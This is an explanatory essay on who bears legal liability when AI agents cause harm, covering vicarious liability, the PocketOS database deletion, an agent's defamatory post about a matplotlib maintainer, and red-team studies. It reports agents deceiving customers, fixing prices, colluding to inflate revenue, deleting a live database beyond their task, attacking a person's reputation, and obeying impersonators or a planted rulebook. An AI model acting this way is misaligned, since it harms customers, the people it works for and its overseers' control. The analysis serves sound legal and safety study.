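American lawyers call this doctrine respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Courts developed its third requirement partly in cases about horse-drawn vehicles. In the English case of *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant had taken his employer's cart out of its way and knocked down a pedestrian. Lawyers still use the words "detour" and "frolic" from the judge's instructions to the jury. He said that the employer was liable if the driver had made a detour while on his employer's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own".

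An employer doesn't escape liability for an employee's act just by forbidding it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus, which overturned. His employer had given him written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because he had been doing its work, however badly. The employee's motive can matter more than the employer's orders. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had put his colleagues' payroll data online, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employee who pursues an independent course of conduct without meaning to serve any purpose of the employer is outside the scope of employment.

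Dan's emails are a detour at most. He sent them to finish his assigned work, and the shop would probably be liable even if its staff handbook prohibited lying to customers. If he had used customers' card numbers to buy himself a bicycle, the shop would have a much better chance of showing that he was on a frolic.

### The missing wrong

If the AI agent makes up the recall and sends the same 40 emails, the caterer can at least argue that the required relationship exists, because the shop decides what the agent may do and can switch it off at any time. The emails are also as closely connected with the work as Dan's were. But only a person can commit deceit, and the agent is not legally a person, so the caterer can't show that an employee of the shop wronged her.

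The same obstacle exists in English law if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right that AI has no legal personality. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the taskforce's statement doesn't bind courts, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* stresses that the statement describes existing law rather than proposing reforms.

Oddly, the shop has to pay if Dan lies, but perhaps not if it replaces Dan with software that sends the same email. AB 316 doesn't obviously change this, because the shop would be arguing that the caterer hadn't proved deceit by anyone, not that the AI acted autonomously. She could still argue, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, that the false statement was the shop's own and that the shop made it carelessly. But then she would have to prove carelessness, which she wouldn't have to do if Dan had lied.

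In English law, the doctrine of non-delegable duties of care could also help in a few settings. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce's final statement covers it in more detail than the draft did. A business that owes such a duty can't discharge it simply by handing the work to somebody competent. For example, a hospital may have to compensate a patient for careless treatment by an outside contractor. Because the duty is the hospital's own, a patient wouldn't need to argue that an AI agent counts as an employee, though a court would still need some standard for deciding whether the agent's treatment plan was careless. A shop selling pans is unlikely to owe its customers such a duty.

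### Treating the agent as if it were an employee

Some legal scholars think the missing wrong matters much less than this suggests. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI system to a "judgment-proof" employee, one who could never pay a successful claimant. When such an employee causes harm, the employer pays instead, and Lior would have the human principal pay for an AI system's harm in the same way. She considers comparisons with products, animals and slaves, and argues that they all reduce to this structure, in which a human answers for something that can't answer for itself.

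Lior's main reason is the practical one that victims can't protect themselves against an AI system they know nothing about, whereas the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. This is a good argument for making the shop pay, but a penniless employee has still committed a wrong, whereas with an AI agent there is no wrongdoer at all. Lior openly favours strict liability, so her argument is best read as a proposal for what the law should become.

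The proposal also needs a limit. If the shop paid for every loss its agent caused, it would have to compensate customers for decisions a human clerk could lawfully have made, such as refusing a refund on a bowl the customer had dropped. A court could set one by asking whether the same act would have been a wrong if an employee had done it. That test works well for the recall emails but less well for negligence, because the court would have to decide how careful an AI agent ought to be. A reasonable human may not be the right comparison for software that can read 400 complaints in a minute.

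Gervais and Nay (2026) go further in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and argue that existing law already contains what courts need. They don't think an AI system should be a legal person with rights, but they argue that attributing its behaviour to someone doesn't depend on its legal status. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target", they write. Courts have long found that companies intended things, although companies have no minds, and Gervais and Nay see no reason why a court couldn't attribute an AI agent's behaviour to the business that uses it.

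They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's behaviour as intentional:

- how far the agent went beyond what a human had told it to do;
- how persistently it pursued its goal;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the people in it.

The same behaviour might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a prosecution. For the recall emails, a court could find that the agent chose to lie in pursuit of its goal, without being told to, and that customers naturally believed a message from the shop. It could then attribute the deceit to the shop.

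An employer who gives an employee broader tasks becomes liable for more of what the employee does. Gervais and Nay think a deployer should likewise be liable for more of what its agent does if it writes a broad system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). A shop that lets its agent do whatever clears the backlog would therefore be responsible for more than one that only lets it approve refunds. On this view, giving an agent more autonomy increases the deployer's liability, although defendants would like autonomy to count in their favour.

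The comparison with companies is of limited help, though, because a court that finds a company knew or intended something normally takes that state of mind from one of the company's people, or pieces it together from what several of them knew. Nobody at the shop knew anything about a recall. The rule on scope of employment that Gervais and Nay quote also concerns employees, who can commit wrongs of their own. A court that followed Gervais and Nay would be extending the law fairly modestly, and would remove the odd advantage the shop gets from replacing Dan.

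It would also have to decide who the employer is. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that respondeat superior doesn't fit AI, partly because many parties shape an agent's behaviour. This is a serious problem when an agent has no obvious user, but it seems manageable in the shop's case. The agent was doing the shop's work, on the shop's system, for the shop's benefit, so the caterer could sue the shop. The shop could then try to recover the money from the software company, if their contract allowed it.

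### Deception that nobody asked for

The recall emails are fictional, but AI agents have behaved in similar ways in experiments. Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, attributes one such study to New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement and dates it to May 2026. But the study appears to be by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business settings.

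Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes how Soltes and Jung had 20 commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints, and it paid $2 a day plus a charge for the text it processed. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

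The agents refused refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation, and made up company policies to avoid accepting returns. Some fixed prices, including three that formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke down when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. As the cost of thinking added up, agents stopped weighing refund requests carefully and rejected most of them, often without looking at them. Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate and says that the agents' reasoning logs sometimes resemble a guilty mind. The Gazette describes what the agents did but gives no rates for each model, so its account is evidence that such conduct happens but doesn't show how common it is.

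In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, under the name Charlie Downs, sent a price-fixing email inviting a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Its reasoning included contacting the competitor about prices as a routine task for the day, after placing an order with a supplier and before checking its balance.

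Newer models do this too. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put AI agents in charge of two coffee roasters and gave each a revenue target of $20,000. Two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at about 60 times the market price, so each firm recorded $30,000 in revenue without gaining any real business. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, GPT-6 Astra still proposed such a deal on the first day, but Claude never accepted. A company that tests its agent with only one trading partner could easily miss the problem.

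Gervais and Nay simulated 100 negotiations over a software licence, in which agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. In another 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while the researchers' setup kept breaking things such as file permissions and configuration files. The agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed much of the setup, ran the trials and made the first evaluation with little human steering, so other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies heavily on the figures.

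If a human employee had done these things, most of them would fall within the scope of employment. The vending agents deceived customers to make money for the business while doing the work it had given them. This is much closer to the bus driver in *Limpus* than to the auditor with a vendetta. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on civil liability for agents, uses frolic and detour, alongside strict product liability, to analyse what it calls "autonomous drift". But an employee on a frolic has normally gone off to pursue some interest of their own, and an agent that cheats to reach its employer's target hasn't done that. A better candidate would be a refund agent that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email and sends the stranger the shop's money, because it would be serving someone else's purpose. Even then, the shop might have been careless in leaving the agent open to such a trick.

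Even so, an employer isn't vicariously liable for conduct within the scope of the work unless someone has committed a wrong. The experiments may be more useful to a claimant in negligence. AB 316 lets a shop argue that it couldn't have foreseen its agent's behaviour, but that argument gets weaker as researchers publish more examples of agents deceiving customers for profit. Gervais and Nay think that continuing to use such an agent without proper safeguards could eventually amount to recklessness. Recklessness would require the people in charge to have actually known of the risk, so a manager who had never heard of these studies would be negligent at most.

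Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the managers who oversee the software responsible, but he notes that much of the saving from using an agent disappears if a manager has to check every decision. Holding managers responsible might also blame the wrong person. In the refund case, the manager set the goal, but the owner had already decided to run the agent without approvals. Vicarious liability would make the business pay, and the business can change both the goal and how it supervises the agent.

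### When the legal agent is the software company

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, avoids the problem of personhood because the alleged legal agent is a company, Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. He was rejected every time, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

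Three federal statutes that prohibit discrimination based on race, age, disability and other characteristics define an employer to include the employer's agents. Mobley argues that Workday was such an agent because employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. This differs from ordinary vicarious liability, in which the employer is liable for what someone else did, because it would make the agent liable for its own discrimination. Workday is a legal person, and Mobley can argue that its screening had a discriminatory effect, so the claim doesn't require the software to be a person or anyone to have intended to discriminate.

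In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to go ahead. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in the hiring decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and Lin saw no good reason to distinguish between software and a human doing the same job. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it found workers for employers. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.

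The theory wouldn't apply to every software supplier. A company that sells a spreadsheet hasn't taken over its customer's hiring, even if the customer uses the spreadsheet to reject applicants. The company behind the shop's refund agent is closer to Workday, since its product decides what happens to each request. But the caterer isn't claiming discrimination, and no similar statute extends the shop's duties to its legal agents. She would have to show that the software company itself wronged her, most likely by being careless.

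## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS

Vicarious liability matters when an agent harms an outsider. In April 2026 an AI agent instead harmed the business using it, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS had suppliers but no employer to sue, and its contracts with those suppliers strongly affected who would bear the loss.

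### Nine seconds

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent hit a login credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

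The agent needed a token for that, a string of characters that works like a password between programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but Railway's servers accepted it for many other operations too. The agent sent one command that deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the live customer database and the backups attached to it.

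The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning drivers turned up to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The data was eventually recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it had taken 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, as its employee Mahmoud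 Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. If the recovery was that quick, much of the harm came from the wait rather than the deletion.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and called its answer a confession. The agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asks for them.

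The agent's apology is weaker evidence than it looks, and the record of the command shows what happened much more reliably. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the action, and IMDA cautions that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works may not explain its actions faithfully. The instruction the agent quoted was also about git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and deleting storage at Railway isn't a git command. Crane can still fairly complain that a written rule didn't stop the agent.

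### The decisions behind the deletion

The agent could do this much damage only because of a combination of choices by several people. Railway's API, mentioned in the table below, lets programs send commands to Railway's servers.

| Decision | Who made it | What a different decision would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS | The agent would have had no means of deleting the volume |
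| Offering a token with such wide powers, without a clear warning | Railway | Its servers might have refused the command |
| Carrying out deletions through the API at once | Railway | PocketOS could have undone the deletion |
| Letting the deletion of a volume reach its backups | Railway | Crane could have restored a recent copy himself |
| Letting the agent run the command without a person's approval | Cursor, and perhaps PocketOS through its settings | Someone might have stopped it |
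| Training that left the model willing to guess | Anthropic | The agent might have asked about the credential |

The agent's choice depended most directly on the token. Without access to a token that could delete storage, the agent could have planned the deletion but not carried it out. Training and approvals affected whether it would try. The instant deletion and where the backups were stored affected only how bad the result would be.

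Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS had used a token for its whole account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project. He conceded that the setup process hadn't made the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped. A project token limits a program to one project, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that would let a program change web addresses without also letting it delete storage. If PocketOS had needed the token for its live system, the agent could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

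Railway's decision to delete volumes instantly is the hardest of these to defend. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab had described the software behind that delay before the incident. Railway therefore knew that people delete things by mistake and had a remedy, but it didn't apply that remedy to commands sent by programs until days after the incident. PocketOS was partly at fault too, because Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane had no recent copy anywhere else.

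The case against Cursor depends on facts that are harder to establish. Crane points out that the company advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems, and that in December 2025 one of its staff acknowledged a critical bug after an agent kept running commands the user had told it not to run. That would make it hard for Cursor to call such an event unforeseeable. But Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands automatically, which matters a lot under Cursor's terms.

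Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. California's ban on blaming the AI might not stop Railway from making that argument in court, because the ban covers only defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, and Railway arguably did none of these. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has a similar gap. It lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, PocketOS as both the deployer and a victim, and Railway only as the owner of systems that were involved, although Railway made half the decisions in the table.

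### Where the contracts leave the loss

If PocketOS asked Cursor to pay for the lost weekend, Cursor could point to its *Terms of Service*, under which a user who switches on automatic execution is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, records an earlier change, in June 2025, that made users bear all the risks of relying on AI suggestions in general.

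Model developers write similar terms for the companies that build on their models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make it the "Customer's responsibility to evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate for Customer's use case", and to consider whether a person should review them first. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, from another maker of coding agents, use nearly the same words. Such a clause makes sense for a chatbot, because the user reads the answer before acting on it, but an agent's output may be a command that has already run. The customer's real chance to evaluate comes earlier, when they decide what the agent can access and when it must ask for approval.

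Anthropic's terms limit what a customer can recover if something goes wrong. The services are provided "as is", and the terms exclude damages for lost data and lost profits and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer who pays $200 a month and loses $150,000 of business could therefore recover $2,400 at most, and probably nothing, because the terms exclude that kind of loss. The limits apply to claims in contract, negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law permits. California law, which governs these terms for customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm, but nobody has suggested either here.

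An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against someone else. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against a third party who alleges that using Claude infringed intellectual property, and will pay what a court awards. Unless a tool maker has negotiated something better, Anthropic's promise covers it if its agent copies another company's code, but not if the agent deletes another company's records. The customer must also indemnify Anthropic against claims over prohibited uses or data the customer supplies, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to that obligation.

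A claimant might try to avoid all this by suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs, especially if it has no contract with the company it is suing. A car rental firm that lost its Saturday bookings, for example, has a contract with PocketOS but probably none with Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. However, under the economic loss rule, American courts seldom allow a claim in negligence or product liability for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to the claimant's other property.

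The rule has two main justifications. The first is that when a product merely fails to work, the buyer could have bargained for a warranty, and tort law would upset that bargain. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), when it rejected product liability claims over ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The second is that one careless act can cause financial losses for an almost unlimited number of people. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost when a long gas leak drove residents out of the area.

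There are exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose slow building work had cost it customers, although the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. The work was on that restaurant's own premises, so the harm to it was easy to foresee. A rental firm would struggle to show that Railway or Anthropic had anything like so direct a connection with its bookings. It could also argue that the deleted records were its property, which would take the claim outside the rule, but American courts have disagreed about whether data counts. (The European Union's new product liability rules do treat some lost data as damage.)

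So most of the loss stays with the rental firms and PocketOS. The firms can claim only what their contracts with PocketOS allow, and PocketOS can pass little of the loss on to its suppliers. This is arguably reasonable, since PocketOS knew which data mattered and could have kept another copy or bought insurance. It is less reasonable where the supplier could have prevented the loss more easily, as Railway could, and where a small customer had no realistic chance of negotiating. Railway fixed its API anyway, but Crane's post was attracting wide attention that week, with more than 6.8 million views by 30 April according to Leib, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

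### Who owns the agent

Contracts between companies don't settle who inside each company should have prevented the deletion. IMDA's framework is the most detailed official attempt to assign that responsibility. Singapore Legal Advice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes it as a set of guidelines, so breaching it isn't in itself a legal wrong. A court could still consider it when deciding what reasonable care requires.

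IMDA divides the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and what data the agents may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Security teams set the basic protections and try to break those protections. Employees who use the agents follow the rules and report problems. Every agent should also have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The organisation should keep a central list of its agents and their permissions.

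PocketOS's agent used Crane's token, so Railway's servers handled its command like one from any ordinary script. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't give an agent powers they don't have themselves, but this wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because Crane was allowed to delete his own database. IMDA also recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and having them expire when the task or session ends. Either measure might have prevented the deletion.

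If nobody is available to approve an irreversible step, such as permanently deleting data, IMDA wants the system to refuse by default. It also prefers controls built into the system over prompt instructions, which an agent may ignore. Crane came to the same view, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might decide when to require human approval. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems. Sorting tasks this way wouldn't have been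 enough at PocketOS, because the agent started a routine job in a test environment and then acted outside that environment. The agent's permissions also have to prevent it from taking actions outside the category it was assigned.

IMDA also tells organisations to agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what. If gaps remain, they should reconsider the deployment or keep the agent away from sensitive data. For a small company that has to accept a supplier's standard terms, keeping the agent away from that data is often the only realistic option. A small company may also not have four teams. Crane created the token himself, and in a business that small, the person who owns the agent may also approve its permissions and use it every day.

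### The person who clicks "approve"

A serious objection to requiring human approval for every risky step is that it also gives the company someone to blame when a step goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

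Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators had to judge the level from another tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that were sending water to the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were relying on information that other people had chosen to give them.

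A developer who approves 200 commands a day is in a similar position. The command that deleted PocketOS's database used curl, which developers also use to fetch documentation. Someone might have approved the command out of habit, or allowed all curl commands weeks earlier, and would then have looked responsible for the whole disaster.

IMDA proposes asking for fewer approvals and making them easier to understand. In its case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, the agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them or run commands. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and the system can ask again if a command resembles one the user has allowed but looks riskier. IMDA also proposes that organisations check whether the approvals work by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they say no.

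This answers much of the objection, if the organisation uses the results to improve the system. Reviewers who approve everything in two seconds most likely do so because they get too many requests or can't understand them. But IMDA also suggests using the data to find "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm, and a company looking for a scapegoat could easily misuse that.

It is fair to hold someone responsible for an approval if they could tell what they were approving, had time to think about it, and were free to refuse. Crane would have learned very little from a request to delete volume 3d2c42fb, but he would have understood a warning that he was about to delete the live database and its backups. Railway was best placed to provide that warning.

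## An agent whose owner was unknown: the attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Crane knew which companies were behind the agent that deleted his database, but nobody could tell Shambaugh who was running the agent that attacked him.

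### A rejected speed-up

Maintainers decide which changes go into a shared project. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh explains that coding agents had been flooding projects like his with poor submissions. Matplotlib therefore required every submission to involve a human who understood the change. An account called MJ Rathbun then proposed replacing one function with a faster one. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer's files, programs and messaging accounts and lets it work unattended. Shambaugh closed the submission because he had reserved the task for human contributors.

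The agent listed what it did next in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record and found that the project had accepted at least seven of his speed improvements. One gave a 25% gain, while the agent's change gave 36%. The agent wrote an article, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its website on 11 February, and posted a link under the closed request. In the article it claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom".

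Shambaugh gave his reasons in his second post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. He had written up the task as an easy first contribution for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later dropped the idea because the gain was fragile and depended on the machine.

The agent apologised but left the article online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using made-up quotations from Shambaugh that its reporter had generated with AI. The site withdrew the piece and the reporter apologised, so readers knew who was responsible. Shambaugh pointed out in The Shamblog that nobody had taken responsibility for MJ Rathbun.

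### What the owner disclosed

The agent's owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the details in The Shamblog. The owner called the project a social experiment. The agent had its own virtual machine and accounts. The owner switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders, and blog often about its work.

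The owner supervised the agent only through messages five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional" and kept it running. The owner apologized conditionally, writing "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*.

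The owner also shared SOUL.md, a plain-English file that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. It contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", but also a rule against being an asshole. The agent could rewrite this file, and the owner didn't know when "Don't stand down" had first appeared.

None of this proves how far a person steered the attack. Shambaugh put odds on three explanations:

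| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without direction or approval | 75% | It worked for 59 hours without a long break, published the article eight hours in, and wrote faster than a person could |
| The owner ordered or approved the article | 20% | The owner is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and has released no full activity logs |
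| A person wrote it while posing as an AI | 5% | An early study estimated that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

The 59 hours are good evidence that software was running the account, but the owner could still have sent it a one-line instruction in the seventh hour. The owner's statement even includes "I did tell it what to say", although the context suggests a missing "not". Some journalists were more sceptical than Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to "the alleged AI agent" and points to the amount of human activity on Moltbook.

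Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because personalised harassment has become easy either way. But it would matter a great deal in court, because if the owner ordered the article, this is an ordinary libel case except that an AI agent wrote the text.

### Defamation when the owner hasn't read the article

To win a defamation suit against the owner in an American court, Shambaugh would have to show that the owner published a false and damaging statement of fact about him, and did so with the required degree of fault.

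Publication means communicating the statement to at least one other person, deliberately or carelessly. The owner told the agent to blog in public and to respond without asking, so a court could well treat the article as the owner's, just as it would treat a purchasing tool's order as the shop's. The owner might reply that they had meant to publish notes about bugs. Shambaugh could also rely on what happened afterwards. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court let a jury hear a woman's claim against the owners of a bar over a message about her on the toilet wall, because the bartender had heard about it and hadn't promptly removed it. MJ Rathbun's owner learned of the reaction, controlled the agent's machine, and left the article up. On that argument, it doesn't matter whether the owner had read the article in advance.

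Falsity doesn't depend on who read the article either, but it may be the weakest part of Shambaugh's case. Although he says the agent presented invented details as fact, the article's main factual claim, that he closed the request because an AI submitted it, is close to the truth. Much of the rest is about his motives, and American courts usually treat claims about motives as opinion, especially when the writer gives the facts behind them. Shambaugh would have to identify the invented details and show that they damaged him.

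English law could be harder on the owner here. A defendant can plead honest opinion, but the defence generally fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and an owner who never read the article held no opinion about Shambaugh.

The required state of mind depends on who is suing. In most American states, a private person need only prove negligence, and an owner who gives an agent a combative personality, tells it to blog often and doesn't read the posts looks fairly careless. The owner could argue that nobody expects a bug-fixing tool to attack people, but that argument is weaker since the February 2026 attack.

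A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to check the facts isn't enough. An owner who never opened the article can't have doubted what was in it, so reading less makes an owner safer if a politician sues. Courts make an exception for publishers who deliberately avoid the truth, but "dont ask me" sounds more like laziness than fear of the answer.

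Claimants are looking for ways around this. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements that its AI tools generated, and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. The theory relies on incriminating statements that the chatbot allegedly generated about what Google knew. Like the confession from PocketOS's agent, these statements may be invented.

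Shambaugh would struggle to find a better defendant than the owner. A federal statute protects GitHub, which hosted the article, from most claims over what its users post. OpenClaw's default personality file encourages an agent to have opinions and to rewrite the file, but OpenClaw is general-purpose software that hundreds of thousands of people have installed. It isn't clear which company's model produced the article. The AI Incident Database lists the deployers as an unknown person and MJ Rathbun itself, but a court couldn't order the agent to pay damages.

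### When strangers can instruct the agent

MJ Rathbun's owner is the obvious person to hold responsible, once someone finds them, but an owner's responsibility is less obvious when other people can also tell the agent what to do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six OpenClaw agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, and could rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. They were looking for what could go wrong, so the results don't show how often it would.

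In one case, a researcher called Natalie asked an agent named Ash, which belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it offered a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved it, and approved it again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported success, but the secret was still on the mail provider's server. Chris had to reinstall the software.

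Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Chris, the agent itself, the makers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model, and leave the question open. Natalie seems most at fault to me, if she understood what the reset would do.

She was the only person who had the harmful step in mind before it happened. Chris contributed by running an agent that took orders from people other than its owner.

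The developer bears more of the responsibility in another case. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it unredacted, including the social security number, bank details and medical information. The stranger was plainly at fault, but an owner who had tested Jarvis by asking for the number directly would have had good reason to think the information was safe.

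Impersonation makes it even harder to blame the owner. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was wrong. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the same false name, and the impostor got it to delete its memory files and change who had administrative access. Natalie later impersonated Chris the same way. She told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha", named after a biblical villain, was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and said it should warn everyone. Within minutes, people who had received Ash's email were asking Natalie about it.

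If Haman Harasha had been a real person, Natalie would have been liable for a deliberate lie. Chris neither wrote the message nor knew about it. At most he was careless not to put his permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, which Shapira and colleagues suggest as a partial fix. But the recipients saw a message from Chris's agent, with no sign that Natalie was involved.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to a shared rulebook, then edited the rulebook so that Ash tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the Discord server. Shapira and colleagues consider this weakness structural, because a language model receives instructions and other text in the same stream and can't reliably tell them apart. A claimant may therefore find it hard to show that one developer's product was unusually defective. An owner is easier to criticise if they know about the weakness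 and still give an agent wide powers and a public inbox.

The study also gives some support to the sceptics in the argument about MJ Rathbun. Its agents ran on the same software as MJ Rathbun and rarely started anything unprompted, even when their owners told them to act autonomously, though faulty scheduling may partly explain this. The two accounts are still compatible, because MJ Rathbun's owner had explicitly told it to schedule its own work and stop asking questions.

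### If no owner can be found

MJ Rathbun's owner chose to come forward, but another owner might not. An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) considers agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. It concludes that agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail in such cases because there is no one to hold liable. It proposes a system modelled on the rules for aircraft, ships and lorries, including registration, proof of ability to pay, and a power to suspend the agent. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider similar measures for robots, including a register, compulsory insurance and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons".

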